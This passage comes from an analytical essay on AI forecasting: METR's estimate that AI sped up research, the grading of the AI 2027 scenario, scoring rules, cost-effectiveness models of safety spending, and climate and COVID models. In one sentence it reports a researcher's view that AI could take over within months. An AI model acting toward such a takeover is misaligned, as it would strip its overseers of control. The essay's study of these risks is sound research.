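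Filtering the old model's runs keeps its formulas, but the usual response to such a surprise is to shift belief towards formulas that made the result more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group had put 80% on its own model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and 20% on a rival that gave it 30%. After the result, the group should put about 65% on the rival, or less if it doubts the 1.7x figure itself.

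### Which link was stronger than expected?

Davidson separates the forecast of when AI will automate research from the forecast of what happens afterwards. Davidson describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces more capable AI.

The METR assessment changed his view most on the first link. ECI scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he would not have expected that to create so much extra labour. His view of the second link changed only slightly, because computing power for experiments may still be the limit. He also made a small change on the third, since part of the faster progress in late 2025 may have come from improvements being easier to find.

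He therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate research, and moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He described himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Under his scheme, anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but denies that AI caused it has to name another cause, such as more hiring, more experiments or easier discoveries.

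### Other explanations for the speed-up

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed his mind within about two weeks, and he points to the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If experiment compute grew at twice its trend rate, Greenblatt's formula gives 1.24x faster progress without any additional help from AI.

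That would explain roughly a quarter of the 0.9x excess in METR's main trend line. METR had already attributed about a fifth of the excess to causes other than AI, so a doubling alone hardly changes its conclusion. Tadepalli's later estimate that AI accounts for less than half requires experiments to matter more than this. His reasons for thinking that Anthropic bought more computing power seem sound, but only Anthropic knows how much it bought.

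His doubt about the step from AI research to other fields applies to the 35% to 65% chance of an AI that matches experts at nearly everything, not to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because METR studied only AI research.

He also cites Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals in public models during 2026 even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were now decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a company can catch up in public models while its internal models still lag.

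In a post added to the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) offers an explanation that requires no help from AI. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores show no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic began to benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. METR's lower figure of 1.4x for all developers fits this account fairly well, since much of the industry had already sped up during METR's baseline period.

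The timing of the acceleration is uncertain too. Anthropic's Mythos models were larger than its Opus models, and dprkay found that METR's graph fits quite well with a jump in scores when Mythos arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but not against this mixture. If AI caused 80% of the change in slope, the mixture implies a speedup of about 1.5x. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump. The internal models make the acceleration visible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

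All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and progress on benchmarks may be diverging from progress on useful work. Naam concluded from company data on real tasks that the tasks in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as those AI could complete inside OpenAI and Google at 80% success. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend implied. Real tasks are messier, which could explain a constant gap between benchmarks and real work, but a widening gap suggests that growth in benchmark scores overstates growth in useful ability. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, so the estimate is compatible with Naam's data, but forecasters who extend it to all of AI research have to assume that AI will improve as quickly on the messy parts.

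### How far other people moved

Other forecasters also shortened their estimates, though not all by as much. Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he added that it would surprise but not shock him if none had appeared by the end of 2028, even if nobody tried to slow down. He noted that small differences in an accelerating trend make large differences in dates. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose essay *Takeoff speeds* had been a standard argument for a gradual takeoff, now sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months.

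Mowshowitz thought many of these people were late. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5x or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and staff at the leading companies had been making similar claims for months. The AI Futures Project had noted such claims in April but given them little weight, because many other researchers expected slower progress. Discounting Anthropic's claims was sensible, since a company about to sell shares to the public has reasons to exaggerate, but by August the project's published distributions gave almost no probability to the company being right.

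## How can a model of AI progress be tested before its forecast date?

The August version of the AI Futures Model failed a test within three months, when METR's assessment implied a speed-up that the model had given less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. For most models, evidence that clear takes longer to arrive. Until then, a modeller can run the model from a past date, check it on data withheld from it, compare its early predictions with events, or score the probabilities it gave.

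### Running the model from a past date

A backtest starts a model at an earlier date, with only the information available then, and compares its output with what happened next. The three-input formula does badly on this test. According to Lifland and colleagues, surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Starting from 1.25x, the formula gives only about 1.7x after seven months with Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, and 2x with a doubling time of 3.5 months.

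The forecasters point out that Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model in that period, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. They therefore date it to when the trend would have reached its level, which stretches the seven months to about a year and produces the 3.5-month figure. A one-off jump is a fair reason for a correction, but a modeller who already knows the result can justify almost any correction. Kokotajlo also chose his five months after seeing the surveys, so the test was not clean even before this correction.

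Backtests are good for finding mistakes, such as the missing subtraction that titotal found by running the *AI 2027* model backwards. Passing one is much weaker evidence that a forecast is right, because the effect that matters most may have been tiny in the past.

In Kwa's eight-input model, for example, AI's help raises research output 2.6-fold by 2033 when every input is in the middle of its range. Running the growth rates of January 2026 backwards through the same formulas gives AI about 9% of research tasks in January 2024, which raises output by only 2%. Deleting the feedback loop would therefore barely change the backtest, but it would make the forecast date later. The AI Futures Model is even harder to backtest, because its takeoff depends on AI's research taste, which hardly mattered before 2026.

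### Predicting data the curve has not seen

A curve with more adjustable parameters can nearly always follow old data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict well. A better test is to fit the curve to the data up to some date and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

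Epoch AI ran the comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, which gives an AI five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

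This is strong evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that progress keeps accelerating, because the curve that predicted best has one break and then a steady trend. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

The speed-up may also be narrower than the three measures suggest. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes it easy to train models on them, and progress on other work may not have sped up as much. The lack of a break in WeirdML's trend might be a sign of this, or it might be because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

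The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI's test on the ECI begins in June 2024, when nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models because none had come out. Only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between then and April 2026, when the analysis appeared. Curves that match over six months can still give dates for an Automated Coder that are years apart.

### Grading *AI 2027*

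A detailed scenario includes many predictions that can be checked before its main forecast date. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They gave each a "pace" multiplier, which is 1x if progress matches the scenario and 0.5x if it is half as fast. If an indicator takes nine months to make the progress the scenario predicted for six, its pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67x.

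Lifland and Kokotajlo had 15 numerical predictions. Averaging within each category and then across categories put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. The 15 predictions taken together have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they are more uncertain about how much AI ability computing power will produce than about how much computing power companies will have.

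The choice affects the forecast date of the takeoff. In the scenario, the takeoff begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by the pace gives a start in April 2028 at 58%, December 2027 at 65% and May 2027 at 84%, so the same 15 results can give dates 11 months apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, and got mid-2028.

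Some of the individual grades are just as ambiguous. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04x the pace of a typical model run that reaches the Superhuman Coder in March 2027, but at 0.66x the pace of the faulty curve the team had originally published. Uplift scored badly mainly because the scenario's starting value was too high. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the team wrote the scenario before METR published its experiment in which AI slowed developers down. A low multiplier can therefore reflect either a wrong starting point or slow growth.

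The grade rose as more data came in. A preliminary analysis in July gave about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the average used. By then they had dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached 74.5%. Dropping old predictions is reasonable, but it changes the average even when the pace of AI stays the same.

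The forecasters graded their own work, so outside checks are useful. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written about six months after the scenario, estimated that reality was roughly one month behind, or moving at about 83% of the predicted pace. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded another essay, which had predicted AGI by 2027. It judged three of eight major predictions on track, one wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, a practice other graders could copy.

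Accurate early predictions are also a poor guide to whether the later part of a scenario will happen. The 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* mostly extend existing trends, while its takeoff depends on a feedback loop that had barely started. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

A forecast that is right about technology can also be wrong about politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was right about chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but wrong to predict a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* likewise projected that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, which did not happen.

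### Scoring the probabilities

A forecast that gave an event a 30% chance is not simply wrong if the event happens, so forecasts are graded with a scoring rule, which turns the probability and the outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, the usual rule for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%.

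A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. According to Epoch AI, all three ratings went up, so the Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without the weapons question it would be 0.14. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

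For a whole distribution, the continuous ranked probability score does the same job, and a modeller can calculate it from the runs of a simulation:

score = average distance of a run from the outcome − ½ × average distance between two runs

Suppose two invented forecasts of next year's uplift each have only three possible values, all equally likely.

| Forecast | Score if uplift is 4x | Score if uplift is 7x |
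|---|---|---|
| 3x, 4x or 5x | 0.22 | 2.56 |
| 2x, 4x or 6x | 0.44 | 2.11 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one if it is right, and worse if both are far off. Over many questions, the scoring rule rewards forecasters whose ranges match the size of their errors.

The outcome of a single question is weak evidence about who forecasts better. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027 at 50%, and Lifland put it somewhere above 10%. If none has arrived by then, that outcome will have been at most 1.8 times as likely on Lifland's distribution as on Kokotajlo's.

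### Forecasts and outcomes in 2025 and 2026

About half of the 2025 survey was about benchmarks, and the rest was about real-world effects such as risks and revenue. Half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
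| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's sales for August 2024. But many also expected sales to double or triple in a year, and sales actually rose about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no better than the rest.

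Forecasts for 2026 were worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's forecasts were above average, but he underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment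 by now.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress, but Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that found weak, inconclusive signs of overestimation.

### Did explicit models do better?

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but that is weak evidence for modelling, because the scenario also drew on trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. Its success on computing power is little evidence that the timelines simulation is accurate. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

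The same method also gave later dates when FutureSearch used it, because its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow progress. FutureSearch says that the scenario's forecasters drifted towards its view during 2025 and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. The dates depended on the forecasters' judgement, so it is hard to credit the formulas for a good result.

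Forecasts made without a published model also did well. The 2025 survey's medians were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though only some respondents explained their reasoning. The good forecasts in 2026 seem to have been those that expected the faster trend since 2024 to continue. Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also missed that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. A written formula would have prevented only the second mistake.

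The tables also contain fewer independent outcomes than they appear to. Mathematics scores, coding scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly for much the same reason, so a forecaster who was right about that reason was right about most of them. If the errors of the 15 graded predictions from *AI 2027* have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the predictions contain about as much information as two independent ones. Todd's list mixes people who answered different questions on different dates, and nobody has given a set of forecasters the same questions with and without a model.

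## Can models show how much good AI safety spending does?

Models of AI safety spending usually estimate how much research a sum of money would produce, either by funding it directly or by training people to do it, and how much that research would lower the probability of catastrophe. The modeller then multiplies this reduction by what the catastrophe would destroy. A donor can compare the result with other uses of the money, such as malaria nets.

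Few public models estimate how much good AI safety spending does. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) called for estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a particular charity would reduce extinction risk. (GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500.) The only example Trazzi gave was a yearly review that had no impact figures and had stopped in 2021.

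### One career, from end to end

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a student at the University of Pennsylvania, follows the whole chain for one graduate who becomes a safety researcher.

| Step | Input | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | 3.6 years, at 30% of average output at first and 70% later | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share of the field's work | about 15,000 researcher-years in total | 0.011% |
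| Effect on risk | each doubling of research cuts risk by 5% | risk falls by 0.0008% of itself |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 1 in 16 million |
| Work nobody else would have done | 30% | 1 in 54 million |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 1,700 lives |
| GiveWell's cost per life, adjusted | $5,400 | $9 million |

The career is short because the student assumes that human research stops mattering when AGI arrives, around 2033. Most of the 90 billion people are not yet born. The student adds up future generations of 3.3 billion births each, assuming a 2% chance per generation that humanity dies out for reasons other than AI, then halves the total because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe.

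The post's own total is $13.6 million, not $9 million. The post says each doubling cuts risk by 5%, but its author uses 7% in a later comment. Neither percentage is based on measurement, though 7% comes much closer to reproducing the total.

A larger error was in the fourth row. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member of the group wrote to say that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Because the result is proportional to this figure, correcting it makes the result about 33 times as high. The student didn't know where the wrong figure came from, but thought it was probably introduced while an AI was finding sources.

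*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* addresses nearly the same question and estimates that one extra career averts 49 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The student's chain gives about 0.02. The microdoom model assumes that a field of 100,000 people would remove 20 percentage points of risk, with returns that grow only logarithmically. On that curve, an extra career averts 49 microdooms if the current field has about 350 people. With the 1,100 people the student counts, it would avert 16. Correcting the student's 0.75% raises the student's estimate from 0.02 to about 0.6. These two changes shrink the gap from 2,700-fold to about 26-fold. Part of the rest comes from the short career and the 30%.

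### Counting research-years instead

A modeller can avoid the most speculative steps by estimating only how much research the spending produces. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models in 2023 that measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such unit is a year of present-day work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as useful as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool AI. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the measure to events for working researchers, and a companion model applies it to programmes for students.

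The student model starts from an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who then works for 58 years on a useful topic instead of a useless one. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research-years, or 58 per $1 million. The model then replaces the simple assumptions one group at a time, and the table shows research-years per $1 million after each replacement for three real programmes. The Atlas Fellowship was a $9 million scheme for high-school students.

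| Assumptions replaced so far | Atlas Fellowship | University student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of each kind of research job | 39 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability, and usefulness of the topic | 340 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field, and delay | 4.7 | 140 | 340 |

Paying a very able scientist directly for a year scores 170, so the stipends look better than that and the fellowship much worse.

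The last row depends heavily on a discount rate of 20% a year, under which six research-years done eight years from now are worth one today. The modellers chose this rate because they think early work in a young field attracts others. Someone who thinks safety research gets 20% more useful each year, because researchers will have more advanced AI to study, would give up one research-year today for only 0.23 of one in eight years. The student group includes PhD students, who produce research sooner, so it ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. Anyone who shares Lifland and colleagues' November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should probably use a very high rate.

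Opinions about the value of different research topics affect the results even more. The model gives some topics no value and others 10 or 100 times the value of adversarial robustness, and its builders acknowledge that switching between two plausible sets of weights could change a programme's estimated impact 1,000-fold. Because the model measures impact in research-years, a donor also can't use it to tell whether any of these programmes does more good than malaria nets.

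### Comparing causes

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, published a model in 2023 that does make that comparison. It measures everything in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost. Users enter a probability distribution for each input, and the model runs 150,000 simulations. Each simulation also picks at random whether a project works, does nothing or backfires, so the results show how often the money is wasted. By default, the model counts only what happens in the next thousand years.

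A reader got the figures below using the default settings. The last column shows how the value changes under different attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to bad outcomes or to the chance of achieving nothing.

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Runs with no effect | Range across attitudes to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | none | 1 to 2 |
| A very good health charity | 39 | none | 31 to 39 |
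| Campaigns for better treatment of chickens | 719 | 19% | 221 to 717 |
| AI misalignment project costing $8–28 billion | 154 | over 99.6% | −56 to 154 |

In Rethink Priorities' model, the AI project does better than the health charity on average but worse for a sufficiently cautious donor. The model's default inputs are placeholders, including a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect. Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons, but it has since built a newer one. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the newer model determines how its Cross-Cause Fund divides donors' money.

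Comparisons between similar projects need fewer guesses. Michael Dickens's *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (2026) compares work on making AI follow any goal at all with work on making it care about animals. He put the cost of solving the general problem at $1 billion to $1 trillion, but only the relative cost matters, so this uncertainty cancels out. He estimated that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve (90% range). He also thought each dollar spent on it would attract others, for a total effect of 1x to 10x.

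The animal work came out 1.7 times as cost-effective at making progress on its own problem, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1. The ratio was 2.7 for animal welfare alone. Setting the effect of attracting other money to 1x makes general alignment work 1.5 times as good for animals instead. Dickens concluded that the choice was close, as he had thought beforehand, and admitted that he might have subconsciously adjusted the inputs to match that view.

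### When a few runs decide the average

The averages in these models often come mostly from a small share of the runs. Suppose a modeller is 90% confident that a grant will save between 1 and 10,000 lives, and represents this with a lognormal distribution. The median is 100 lives, but the mean is about 5,000, and about 92% of runs fall below it. The top 1% of runs, all above 67,000 lives, supply 68% of the mean, so the distribution is said to have a heavy tail.

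The standard error of the mean is about half the mean with 10,000 runs, and still 5% of it with a million. Two people who run the same model can therefore disagree about which of two grants is better. More runs fix that, but they don't show where the tail should end. If the modeller decides that saving more than 100,000 lives is impossible and discards those runs, fewer than 1% of the total, the mean drops from 5,000 to about 1,900. With a heavy enough tail the mean is infinite, which is the basis of the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about catastrophic climate change.

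When Rethink Priorities included the distant future in its model, the average value of reducing existential risk was positive in some sets of 150,000 runs and negative in others. The average settled only after billions of runs. It depended mostly on when humanity's successors die out and how fast they spread through space, neither of which anyone knows.

Heavy tails also make the choice of unit matter. Nuno Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), written some years before he posted it, estimates what AI safety work costs per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of risk removed. He multiplied the number of people in the field (300 to 10,000) by their yearly cost ($70,000 to $150,000) and their years of work so far (3 to 7), then divided by the risk they had removed (1 to 200 basis points). The median was $26.7 million per basis point, and the mean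 was $93.8 billion.

That mean is useless to a donor, because it comes from runs in which the field achieved almost nothing and each basis point therefore cost an enormous amount. A donor with a fixed budget wants to know how much risk a dollar removes on average. Sempere's table gives that too, as 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or one basis point per $7.4 million. Both figures come from the same simulation, yet they differ by a factor of more than 12,000.

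A different weakness of his figure is that it describes the average dollar spent so far. *My cost-effectiveness unit*, a 2026 post by an adviser to donors, suggests that the average dollar usually does 1.5 to 50 times as much good as the next one. In one of its examples, AI safety nonprofits spend $1 billion a year and make the future 2% better. If 1% more funding increases that benefit by 0.1%, the next dollar does a tenth as much good as the average one.

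### When to use the mean

The mean is the right figure for a funder who wants to do as much total good as possible, since the total from many grants is their number times their mean. The median describes what a typical grant will achieve. The case for the mean is easiest to accept when a funder can make many unrelated bets, so that the rare successes make up for the failures. But most AI safety grants depend on the same uncertain facts about how dangerous AI is. Some people would still follow the mean, and others would accept a lower mean for a better chance of achieving something. A model is useful to both groups if it reports the mean, the median and the share of runs that achieve nothing.

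A date has no mean if some runs never reach the milestone, and substituting a cut-off year for those runs makes the mean depend on the year chosen. For example, if the Automated Coder arrives in 2032 on average in 90% of runs and never arrives in the other 10%, recording 2100 for the 10% gives a mean of about 2039, and recording 3000 gives about 2129. The median is the same either way. Averaging only the runs in which it arrives is misleading, because a change to the model that turned late arrivals into "never" would make the average earlier. A funder who needs an average should average the payoffs instead, as in the example of the monitoring and training grants, because a grant has a payoff even in runs where the Automated Coder never arrives.

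Averaging the wrong quantity can also distort advice about budgets. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks what share of GDP a country should spend on reducing that risk if its citizens care only about their own lives. Jones drew the inputs from these ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
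| Share of it that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the baseline, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million runs, the best share averages 8.1%, and it is zero in 33.1% of them because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. But a government doesn't know which run it is in, so it has to choose one budget. A calculation using Jones's formulas and ranges puts the single budget with the highest average welfare between 10% and 11% of GDP. This is above the 8.1% average because the runs in which spending matters most have more influence on the best single budget than on the average.

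The third row is the weakest. Jones assumes that every level of effectiveness for safety spending, from no effect to almost complete success, is equally likely. He shows that if spending were five times less effective than his baseline, the best budget would be zero. His conclusion that most people should want large budgets therefore holds only if spending reduces risk by roughly as much as he assumes, and his simulation doesn't test whether it does.

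### Why the best-looking grant usually disappoints

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described a problem they called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten grants are each worth exactly $1 million, and a funder's estimates are right on average but typically off by $0.5 million. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $1.77 million. The funder picks that grant and is disappointed, even though each estimate was unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be the largest overestimate.

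The curse is worse when estimates are rough and there are many of them. The Center for AI Safety used its models to score seven real programmes. A social event at a machine-learning conference, which cost $5,200, scored highest at 29,000 research-years per $1 million, 85 times the score of the best student programme. The event may have been excellent value, but a figure so far above the others is probably at least partly due to error.

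Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, concluded in 2011 that a donor should start from what grants of that kind usually achieve and move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. Suppose 90% of grants are worth between 0.1 and 10 units per dollar. Grant A is estimated at 10 units per dollar, with a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way, and grant B at 100, with a 90% range of a factor of 100 either way. If all the distributions are lognormal, the adjusted averages are about 8 for A and 5.5 for B, so A is the better grant despite its much lower estimate.

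But nobody knows how widely AI safety grants vary in value. If 90% of them are worth between 0.01 and 100, the adjusted averages are about 11 for A and 71 for B, so the speculative grant, B, comes out well ahead. Karnofsky's argument shows that the estimates need discounting, but the size of the discount depends on another guess. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* suggests one source of evidence for that size, by measuring how much uncertainty grows with time. A donor using that evidence would give less weight to estimates of more distant effects.

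*My cost-effectiveness unit* gives a rule for how large the difference between two grants' estimated values must be before we can be confident that one is better. If each value is the product of four independent inputs, and each input has a 50% range of 1.3x either way, then a grant that looks 2.1 times as good has a 75% chance of being better. Those ranges are narrow, given how badly people judge their own uncertainty. If they were 3x either way, the same confidence would require a 22-fold difference. Inputs that both grants share cancel out, so similar projects need a smaller difference.

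### How long the future is

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the last step in these models, estimating the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If it is 20%, a civilisation that survives this century can expect about five more centuries' worth of value, so removing this century's risk is worth 20% of five centuries, or one century. If it is 1%, removing it is worth 1% of 100 centuries, which is also one century. Under this assumption, a higher estimate of the risk doesn't make prevention more valuable, because it also shortens the expected future that prevention saves.

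To get astronomical values, a modeller has to assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000 centuries. People who think the danger is temporary call the present the "time of perils". They can argue that a civilisation that gets safely past advanced AI will have better defences against everything else. They may be right, but their assumption makes a forecast about the next million years the most important input in the model. The student's career model also depends on a long-run forecast, though less heavily. If the chance of extinction per generation is 10% instead of 2%, the number of people at stake falls from 90 billion to about 25 billion.

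*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) raises a separate doubt about ranking extinction prevention first. In standard population models, some other ways of helping people also have effects that last for generations, so preventing extinction is not the only way to benefit the far future.

Jones's approach avoids most of this dispute because it counts only people alive today. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* extends it to people who care a little about strangers, as foreign aid budgets suggest they do, and raises his rough minimum for spending from 1.8% of GDP to 4%. Neither figure depends on assumptions about future centuries, but both depend on an assumption about what the money can buy.

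### Spending that does harm

Safety spending can also make things worse. Sempere notes that people worried about AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted imitators. A commenter on the student's model argued that past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The model leaves out this possible harm, and every career in it does some good.

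Adding a chance of harm need not change the average much. Rethink Priorities' default for a small AI project is a 96.4% chance of no effect. Any effect has a 70% chance of being good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The possibility of harm then lowers the average by only 13%. Harm matters more to cautious donors, as the table's negative figure for the larger project shows.

The calculation assumes that harm is equally likely however much is at stake. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would expand fastest, the average could become hugely negative. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1,000, and a project helps 90% of the time in the small future but only 40% of the time in the large one, and does equal harm the rest of the time. It helps 65% of the time overall, but its average effect is about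 −100. A donor who checks only that a project will probably help could still fund one that does harm on average.

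## What happened when governments relied on models of climate and COVID-19?

Governments have made large decisions with the help of models like those in the earlier sections. For more than a decade, US agencies used climate models to estimate the cost to the world of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the estimates helped them decide how strict to make rules for cars and power plants. In March 2020 the British government relied partly on a simulation of the epidemic when it told people to stay at home. Critics have since examined both kinds of model closely, and events have tested some of the forecasts.

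### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The best known is DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, which runs in five-year steps.

In each step, labour, capital and technology produce the world's output through a Cobb-Douglas function. Output causes emissions, at a rate per dollar that initially falls by 1.5% a year, and climate policy prevents some of them. Part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and each doubling of its concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Warming then destroys some of the output:

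share of output lost = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²

At 3 °C of warming, the loss is 3.1% of output. A poorer world invests less and emits less, which slows further warming. DICE has an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest, as in GATE, and also how far to cut emissions.

The social cost of carbon is the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, the modeller in effect runs the model twice, the second time with slightly more carbon dioxide, and compares people's consumption in every later year. Most of the loss comes decades later, so the modeller has to decide how much a future loss matters today. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $100 of damage 100 years from now counts as $37 today. At 3% it counts as $5, and at 5% as 76 cents.

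| Assumption | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Constant discount rate of 5% | $32 |
| Constant discount rate of 3% | $87 |
| Constant discount rate of 2% | $176 |
| Constant discount rate of 1% | $485 |
| DICE's standard discounting | $50 |
| Standard discounting, damages about three times as high | $124 |

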